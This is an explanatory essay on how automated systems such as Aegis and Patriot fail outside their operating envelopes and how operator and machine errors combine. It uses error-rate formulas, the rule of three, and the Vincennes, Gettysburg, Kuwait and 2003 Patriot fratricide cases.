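# How Automated Systems Fail Outside the Conditions They Were Trained For, and How Their Errors Compare with Those of Their Operators

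## What operator error and machine error are, and why rare conditions produce both

Automated systems identify aircraft for missile crews, fly airliners, steer cars and mark objects in drone video. Many do this better than people would in the conditions they were built for, but they can fail badly in conditions their makers did not foresee or seldom saw. Because a person usually supervises them, either the system or the person may have been wrong when an accident follows. In 2003 a US Army Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British aircraft as a threat, and its crew trusted the classification and fired. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* had correct data on a climbing Iranian airliner, but reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down.

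*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes*, because the two are so alike. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, guide interceptors to them, and can fire without a human command. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to rely on the machine, while the Navy had taught its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgment. The crew of the *Vincennes* still shot down the airliner.

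### The terms

A *machine error* is an output or action of the system that is wrong for the situation, whether or not any part has broken. An *operator error* is an act or omission by the people who run or supervise the system that was wrong given what they could have known at the time. Either can result from a *design error*, an earlier choice in software, training, staffing or procedure that made the later error likely. Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own or allied troops *fratricide*.

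People usually supervise automated systems in one of two ways. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, also called supervisory control, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) argues that much of the risk depends on the time between the machine's first wrong act and the person's correction. A person in the loop has a chance to stop the machine at every step, while a person on the loop must notice the fault, understand it and then intervene. A steering wheel adds real protection in a slow car with an attentive driver, but gives only the illusion of control to a driver who has to seize it in dense traffic at motorway speed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out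 that neither arrangement guarantees the power to intervene, because the person may not understand the system or may be too slow for it, as everyone is in high-frequency trading.

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output, or its lack of output, without adequate checking. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The Patriot crew made an error of commission. The *Vincennes* crew made neither kind of error because they acted against what the data showed, so any account of joint error must include wrong rejections of the machine's output as well as wrong acceptances.

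### Why written rules and learned models fail outside the envelope

A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. Some of its limits appear in the specification, such as a top speed or a minimum amount of daylight, but others are unknown because nobody thought to look for them.

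When programmers write the rules by hand, each rule pairs a condition with a response. In a case that nobody wrote a rule for, the computer still carries out whatever instructions the inputs trigger. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to a retired Air Force general, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force came close to losing the aircraft. Everybody knew where the date line was, but testing had never covered a crossing.

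More testing helps only to a limited extent, because there are too many combinations of conditions to check. Thirty conditions, each either present or absent, make over a billion combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years. A 2015 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which Scharre cites, similarly concluded that autonomous software has too many possible states to test one by one. Besides missing cases, software contains ordinary coding mistakes. Scharre puts the industry average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, though rigorous testing has cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some projects. Even at those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines of code, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

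In machine learning, software derives its rules from examples, called *training data*, instead of using rules written by a programmer. The programmer does not have to foresee every case, because the model extends the patterns in its examples to new inputs. But the training data constrains those patterns only for inputs similar to the examples.

Suppose that a model has to predict braking distance on a dry road, and that its training examples run from 30 to 60 km/h. With ordinary tyre grip, and leaving out the driver's reaction time, a car needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 11 from 45 and 20 from 60. A straight line through the two end points is off by only about a metre at 45 km/h, which measurement noise could easily hide, so the line would pass a test on new cases from the same range. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed. From 120 km/h the car needs about 81 metres,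 and the line predicts 51. A car that relied on this prediction would brake about 30 metres too late and could crash.

The faster car is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Rain is another example, and a worse one for this model because the inputs still look familiar. The speeds stay between 30 and 60, but the model has no input for wetness, so every answer is too short. If the training data did include wet roads, but only four times, the problem would be *sparse data*, meaning too few examples of a condition to learn from it or to measure performance in it. Data on rare conditions are sparse by definition, and errors in those conditions barely lower a system's average score across all conditions.

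*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when conditions change slightly or become ambiguous. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose that engineers test for it early in a design by asking whether performance declines gracefully near the edge of the design domain, and whether a small change in input can cause a large change in output. A lamp that turns from red to green at a reading of 50% does badly on the second test, because it flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. Some systems that learn by trial and reward do badly on the first, because they store what they learn in a lookup table that has no entry for inputs absent from training. Larger learned models tend to fail less visibly, and sometimes with great confidence. For example, Scharre describes image classifiers that found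 animals in images that look like static to people.

Larwood and colleagues' remedies include having the machine warn its operator when it reaches the edge of its envelope, the range of conditions it is expected to face, and adding a safety margin around that envelope. They concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and that validating an envelope is still an open research question. A detector of unfamiliar conditions also depends on someone's choice of which conditions count as familiar. And some facts that matter never enter the data. Wood and Rebera describe a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier who happens to be bathing. Its designers could not have trained it on every circumstance that might make a commander hold fire.

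### What a run without failures can show

A system that passes every test may still fail at some unknown rate. After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, a bound known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

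The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The shortcut works even for short series. For 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%.

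Sixty trials without failure therefore leave room for a failure rate of up to 5%, and 3,000 trials for a rate of up to 0.1%. If a radar crew's system classifies 200 friendly aircraft a day, 60 tests without failure cannot rule out ten wrong classifications a day, while 3,000 can rule out anything much worse than one every five days. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the claim of 0.1% then needs about 4,700 trials.

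In the surgical reports that Eypasch and colleagues examined, nobody had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the risk ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators ask for the same calculation when a trial has not found a particular side effect. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to the research organisation RAND, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's conclusion that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Three divided by the death rate gives the same figure.

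Combat provides too few cases to measure error rates precisely. By Breaking Defense's count, Patriot batteries made 11 launches in 2003, two of which shot down allied aircraft. That is a rate of 18%, but with so few launches the standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%, which is too wide to be of much use. It is also unclear what should count as a trial. Counting every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but did not fire on, instead of only launches, would give a much lower rate. In war, the enemy also changes his behaviour in response to the system, and often nobody establishes afterwards whether an identification was right. Exercises and simulations can provide many trials, but only of situations that their planners thought of.

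Sorting trials by condition shrinks the numbers further. If 3,000 clean trials are spread evenly over 50 combinations of weather, terrain and type of target, each combination has only 60, and its bound is back at 5%. A combination that occurred only twice in testing has practically no bound.

The rule also assumes that every trial resembles the next, which is false under distribution shift. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, concedes that conditions normally change but defends the calculation as a best case, because if the evidence would be too thin even under constant conditions, the claim of safety is certainly too strong. It adds that no one judges a car on mileage alone, since engineers take many precautions before the first test drive and so already have some grounds for confidence. That is fair, and it applies to weapons too. But this confidence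 comes from analysis of foreseen conditions, so it is weakest for the conditions that are also tested least.

Operators also have limited evidence to judge from. A supervisor who has watched a machine give 60 correct answers has good reason to think it is usually right, but not yet that it is right 99 times in 100. After a few thousand correct answers in ordinary conditions, the supervisor still knows almost nothing about how the machine behaves in rare ones. Automation bias can therefore develop even when a supervisor judges a good record in good faith.

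### The error rate of a machine with a supervisor

Let *m* be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, *c* the chance that the operator catches a wrong output, and *o* the chance that the operator overrides a correct one. A wrong result then arises in two ways. The machine errs and the operator misses it, or the machine is right and the operator overrules it. Adding the two gives the joint error rate:

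*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*o*

Wood and Rebera describe the good outcome that *c* measures. A system for security services flags an unarmed person as a threat, an officer sees no weapon in the footage, and nothing further happens. The term with *o* is easier to forget. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that in any checking arrangement, an inspector who rejected everything would catch every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

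The table works the formula inside and outside the operating envelope. The inputs are illustrative and come from no real system.

| Condition | *m* | *c* | *o* | Machine errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Outside, operator as alert as before | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 12.0% | 1.4% | 13.4% |
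| Outside, operator catches fewer errors | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 21.0% | 1.4% | 22.4% |

Inside the envelope, the supervisor lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. Outside it, the joint rate rises to about 22% for two reasons, as the table shows. The machine's own decline raises the rate from 3.9% to 13.4%, and the fall in the operator's catch rate adds another nine points. People put a supervisor beside a machine to guard against bad days, but on these assumptions the supervisor is half as good at catching errors when there are six times as many to catch.

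*c* is likely to fall along with the machine's performance, because fog, clutter or an ambiguous track can degrade the evidence for both operator and machine. Rare conditions also give operators little practice, just as they give the software few training examples. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell a real signal from noise. The cues have to be accessible and timely, and the person must notice them, which poor training, low motivation or wandering attention can prevent. Larwood and colleagues imagine an air traffic controller whose system gives recommendations that take too long to understand. The controller may start to ignore the system, or may follow it without understanding it.

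The two operator rates depend on each other. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models the evidence about an error as a noisy reading whose precision is the sum of baseline evidence, human skill applied over the steps of an inspection, and any automated checker. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of a miss is Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*), where *I* is the precision, *b* the size of the error, *a* a threshold set by the permitted false alarms and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With the table's values and false alarms held at 2%, the drop in *c* from 0.6 to 0.3 corresponds to losing somewhat more than half of the operator's precision. An operator with that poorer evidence could still catch 60% of the errors by becoming more suspicious, but would then override about 10% of correct outputs. When the machine is wrong 30% of the time, this change lowers the joint rate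 from 22% to about 19%. Inside the envelope, the same suspicion would raise the joint rate. The right amount of distrust therefore depends on whether the system is inside its envelope, which the operator often cannot tell.

When a machine is already accurate, an operator can also add more errors than they prevent. Intervention lowers the joint error rate only when the machine's own error rate, *m*, is greater than *o*/(*c* + *o*). With a catch rate *c* of 0.6 and an override rate *o* of 0.02, that threshold is about 3.2%. If the machine errs in only 1% of cases, the same operator raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%.

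Measured values can be worse than the ones in the table. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos and asked human experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught larger errors more often, 55% of those that were four points off on the rating scale against 29% of those that were two points off. If they had overridden every output they rejected, they would have raised the error rate of a machine that is wrong 5% of the time to about 12%. But they seldom acted on their doubts, and revised 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong against 17% where it was right. Rating videos is very different from air defence, but the experiment shows that noticing an error and acting on it are separate steps, and *c* has to cover both.

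The formula also assumes that an operator who catches an error finds the right answer. It counts all errors alike, although treating a friend as an enemy has very different consequences from treating an enemy as a friend. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024), which concerns software that checks other software, partly addresses this by setting separate rates for each label the checked system can give. The formula also treats one decision at a time. Scharre points out that a person who fails to prevent the first wrong engagement may still halt the second, so a supervisor can limit the damage even with a poor catch rate.

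### Operator, machine or design

The errors in the first term of the formula cause harm only when both the machine and the operator err. For these errors, there is no good answer to whether the operator or the machine was to blame, though the press and often the investigators ask this after an accident. Nobody would have died if the Patriot battery had classified the aircraft correctly, or if the crew had rejected the classification. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war, found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine".

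Other people had usually settled the likely values of *m*, *c* and *o* long before the accident, when they chose the training data, the display layout, the length of the course and the number of staff on a shift. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the individual user, technical design and the organisation, and most design errors arise in the last two. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years of experience with Patriot, held that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

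The supervisor's job itself may be a design error. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only task is to approve a machine's actions will lose concentration and, in time, the skill to judge them. Its evidence is mostly historical, and a human check is clearly better than none in a case like the misflagged civilian. Still, the arrangement is odd. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls it ironic because engineers build a system to get around human imperfection and then appoint the same imperfect humans to watch over it.

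People also tend to blame whoever last touched the controls. A widely repeated statistic attributes 94% of American road crashes solely to human error, and Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper's objection that it implies nobody else could have prevented them. In an extreme case, the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system produced false shortfalls in the books of local branches, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. The automation bias was in the organisation above the sub-postmasters, where managers found it easier to believe in hundreds of thieves than in a defective program.

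*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was, distorts the inquiry further. An investigator who knows how the accident ended can pick out the one reading that pointed to the cause, but the operator had hundreds of other readings and nothing to mark that one as important.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells from the work of Charles Perrow, is a good test of the definitions. The emergency cooling system needed a valve open that someone had left closed, and a repair tag hanging from another control hid the light that would have shown it was closed. A second valve stuck open when it should have shut after releasing pressure, and its indicator also failed. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty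 minutes. Meanwhile, they took some steps that were wrong in retrospect.

Scharre refuses to call those steps human error, because the operators acted on the best information they had and "simply could not have known better". He is right about the people in the control room under the definition given above. Somebody else had made an operator error earlier by leaving the valve closed. The stuck valve and the failed indicator were machine errors, and a panel on which a paper tag could cover a vital light was a design error. The same defence is harder to apply to the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had the correct data available. An investigator has to ask how much of that data people under attack, with minutes to decide, could have taken in.

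## USS Vincennes, 1988: a crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had been in the air for seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard that it might be a threat, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats the whole time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, reconstructed those minutes from data tapes and testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

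The ship's combat system, Aegis, links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers, and shares the positions of its targets with other ships. Aegis can fire by itself, but people decided to fire that morning. It measured the aircraft's position, height and speed but did not identify its type, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

Most clues to an aircraft's identity came from its *transponder*, a radio that answers a query with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II. Airliners reply in Mode III, but so do many military aircraft, and Iranian military aircraft had done so in the Gulf while following airline routes. A Mode III code was therefore consistent with a civilian flight but did not prove it.

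The officers in the ship's combat information centre watched four large screens, which showed each aircraft as a symbol on a map. These screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small read-out at each operator's console, for the aircraft that operator had selected.

### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines share with the Iranian military. The *Vincennes* had opened fire on the gunboats four minutes earlier. Aegis detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console, but the flight was too late to match it.

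About three minutes into the flight, the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. He had pointed his query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the query zone did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

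At about the same time, one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks. Rogers told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

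With 20 to 30 seconds left before the decision, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. He feared that the officers had forgotten about the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he repeated his reports whenever the circuit was free. Towards the end he was yelling. The air-warfare officer on Rogers' left passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. Rogers then fired two missiles, which reached the airliner about eight miles from the ship.

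That evening the *Vincennes* sent a report that still contained the crew's version. The tapes show how far it was from the measurements.

| | Aegis tapes | Ship's report that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | none, since Aegis did not identify types | F-14 |

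The control tower had assigned the airliner the code 6760, which it transmitted from take-off until the missiles struck. The airliner was climbing inside its normal air corridor, but the Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the corridor.

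Some of the crew had read the altitude correctly. In radio warnings to the aircraft over three minutes, operators gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. They were reading from the same system as the colleagues who reported a descent. Aboard the *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, two men took the aircraft for a routine pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. The *Sides* was in less danger because the aircraft was not heading towards it.

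### Stress and expectation

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. He found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy, and considered Rogers' decision prudent given what his crew had told him.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They cited fatigue, combat stress and what they called *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The coordinator was sure that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and ignoring every warning, and he reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter probably would.

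The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the month before, US ships in the area had also challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. Airliners were common, but ships very rarely had cause to challenge one, so crews had little data on what such an airliner looked like.

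Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because so little time remained and the aircraft was still closing and silent. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, since without it the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have treated it the same way. The timeline partly supports Crowe, because Rogers asked for permission to fire before the reported descent. But Rogers then let the aircraft pass his own 20-mile limit because one piece of evidence was missing. A correct report of a steady climb might have made him wait again.

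Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for not checking what he passed on. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense did so. The officer had testified that data meant nothing to him at that moment "because I reacted to people". His mistake resembles automation bias, except that he trusted a colleague rather than a machine. The men who mattered most either never looked at the machine's altitude reading or misread it, so the crew did not weigh the reading and then overrule it.

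### The case against the design

A system that works as designed can still be badly designed. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, Crowe recommended that the large screens show vital data separately from other data, and that engineers look for a way to display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

An engineer had asked for something similar in the mid-1970s. Matt Jaffe, whom Jeffrey Ding interviewed for *Machine Failing*, worked for RCA, the company that built Aegis. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind, and he wanted the display to show how fast altitude was changing. Without this, an operator in combat had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction in his head or on paper. Jaffe's managers refused, arguing that the display had little room, that operators already had too much information, that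 the radar's vertical beam was too wide for a reliable calculation, and that the Navy had never asked for it.

Ding traces this refusal to the way the armed forces buy software. Under the *waterfall* method, the customer fixes the requirements, the contractor then designs and builds the system, and operators first try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a specification and the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. The Navy's comments came from senior officers who had not operated such systems. Operators who later found a dangerous gap in the display could do little about it. On Ding's account, the split between users and contractors had therefore created the risk years before the ship sailed.

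Testing could have exposed the gap, but the tests were too easy. A General Accounting Office report cited by Ding found that crews in Aegis trials could predict the direction, timing and type of the next threat, partly because aircraft left the area shortly before each test. The auditors interviewed people before the shootdown, so hindsight bias cannot have shaped their answers.

The track numbers may also have misled the crew. Aegis gives each aircraft a number, and the *Vincennes* first listed the airliner as 4474. The *Sides* had entered the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two entries and adopted 4131, apparently without alerting anyone to the change. According to a later reconstruction that Ding describes, 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have got data on that aircraft, which may well have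 been descending.

Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. Two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator looked up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is much closer to the 445 knots in the ship's report than to the airliner's 385. But the altitude does not match the 7,800 feet, and five seconds is hardly long enough to see a descent. The coordinator, who did most of the reporting, remembered the change of number.

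Ding mentions another explanation, that somebody mistook the falling range for a falling altitude. This fits the coordinator's reports well. He described a loss of 1,000 feet per mile and remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which is what he would have reported if he had read miles as thousands of feet. This explanation does not account for the 7,800 feet that several others remembered, though they may have confused different readings or repeated what they had heard.

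If either explanation is right, the layout of the data helped cause the error, and scenario fulfillment explains at most part of it. Ding is also right that the inquiry could not have cleared the contractor, RCA, because it did not examine the company. By his count, the 153-page report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the Navy feared Aegis would be the next casualty of the affair, until leaked findings blamed the crew.

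But the inquiry's evidence also limits Ding's argument. The missing indicator cannot fully explain the mistake, because other operators read the rising altitude aloud and the air-warfare officer could have checked it at a glance. Rogers also made two decisions that different software purchasing would not have changed. He moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and gave that officer's post to a less experienced man who had not finished qualifying. According to Crist, this removed a second check on the reports. Accounts that Ding cites in a footnote also fault Rogers for pursuing the gunboats so aggressively that he left himself little time.

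It is also unclear whether closer contact with users would have produced the indicator. RCA already had a combat veteran on the project, and his managers overruled him for reasons that Jaffe considers partly valid. Ding shows that a known weakness in the display went uncorrected and made a misreading more likely and harder to catch, but not that the split between the Navy and RCA was the main cause of the shootdown. The query zone that stayed behind at Bandar Abbas may support his argument better than Jaffe's indicator does, because the crew's certainty began with the F-14 label, which the query zone probably produced.

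### Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake, this time with faulty equipment. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the crew of the USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US F/A-18 fighters that were returning to their carrier, having mistaken them for anti-ship missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet.

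The Navy released its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several equipment faults. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe system, which queries transponders, had failed intermittently during the deployment and was not working at the time. The data link that shares aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. Navy officials said the identification problem involved Aegis software across the fleet, and they had since spent over $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies.

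The crew also made errors. They had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command, so those on watch did not know the identification system was down. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strike. The investigators held the captain responsible, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their view that his decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent".

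The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower than the investigation. Its paragraph on the *Gettysburg* lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention the equipment. As in 1988, someone who read only the short version would blame only people.

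The two inquiries also held their captains to different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted sensibly on what his crew told him. The *Gettysburg* investigators considered all the information available to the captain, and whether he could have understood the faults and compensated for them. Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly by that stricter standard, since the correct altitude was available on the console of the officer next to him.

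### Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and their crews parachuted to safety. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that enemy fire was not the cause, but declined to say more. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by NDTV, an unnamed US official said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistakenly launched three missiles at the American jets. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

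That account is uncertain. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the losses, reported that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, and that the United States and Kuwait had acknowledged friendly fire but given no details while they investigated. CBS News' later report, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), also relied on unnamed sources for its account of Kuwaiti friendly fire.

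If the unnamed official is right, a pilot made this mistake, and no automated system decided to fire. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the mistake perplexing, because an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft and allied pilots learn to query a transponder before firing. It is unclear whether the American jets' transponders were on.

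## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: crews that trusted a wrong classification

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three men aboard. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had misread correct data, the Patriot crews accurately read displays showing enemy missiles that did not exist.

Each Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van from which two soldiers run the engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

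### Two modes, one adapted from a nuclear defence

In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies each object and ranks the threats, but a launcher fires only after an operator approves, so the operator is "in the loop." In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop." An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

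An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode were adapted from those of Safeguard, the first anti-ballistic-missile system the United States put into service, in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a commander gave permission to engage, its computers did most of the rest. That much automation suited the task, because few friendly objects fly at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war a wasted interceptor matters far less than a warhead that gets through.

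Patriot works in lower airspace, where most of the traffic may be friendly and a descending aircraft can resemble a missile. Hawley calls the engagement rules "brittle" in this setting because they treat every case as clear-cut. Patriot used Safeguard's rules outside the conditions they were designed for. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without stopping it.

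When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched the mode on. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues found, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

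The record behind that confidence was weak. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer claimed Patriot had stopped up to 80% of the Scuds, but congressional auditors later credited it with no more than four of 47. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode, and he had tried and failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 war, a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

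### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs how a Patriot battery destroyed the second.

Coalition aircraft used two transponder replies for Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. Ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. It then failed, probably because it lost power, and investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The navigator checked his switches at the right times and found nothing wrong, since some power failures did not set off a cockpit warning.

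The pilot began his descent at the published speed and height. The approach procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries; if they had, the aircraft might have taken another route. The battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, and displayed it as a missile flying straight at the battery. The classification criteria were broad enough to fit the Tornado's descent because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have.

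The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so querying the same dead transponder again could add almost no independent evidence for the classification.

The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only link to battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which may be why it never got the codes. The codes might not have helped, because a power failure could have disabled both modes. The poor link also kept the crew from seeing the wider air traffic picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concludes that the battery depended on a single source of identification,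 which failed.

The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules also allowed it to fire in self-defence. According to the ministry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

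Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. This matters for judging the crew, because in a minute they could have asked the neighbouring battery's operators what they saw, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the classification on the display.

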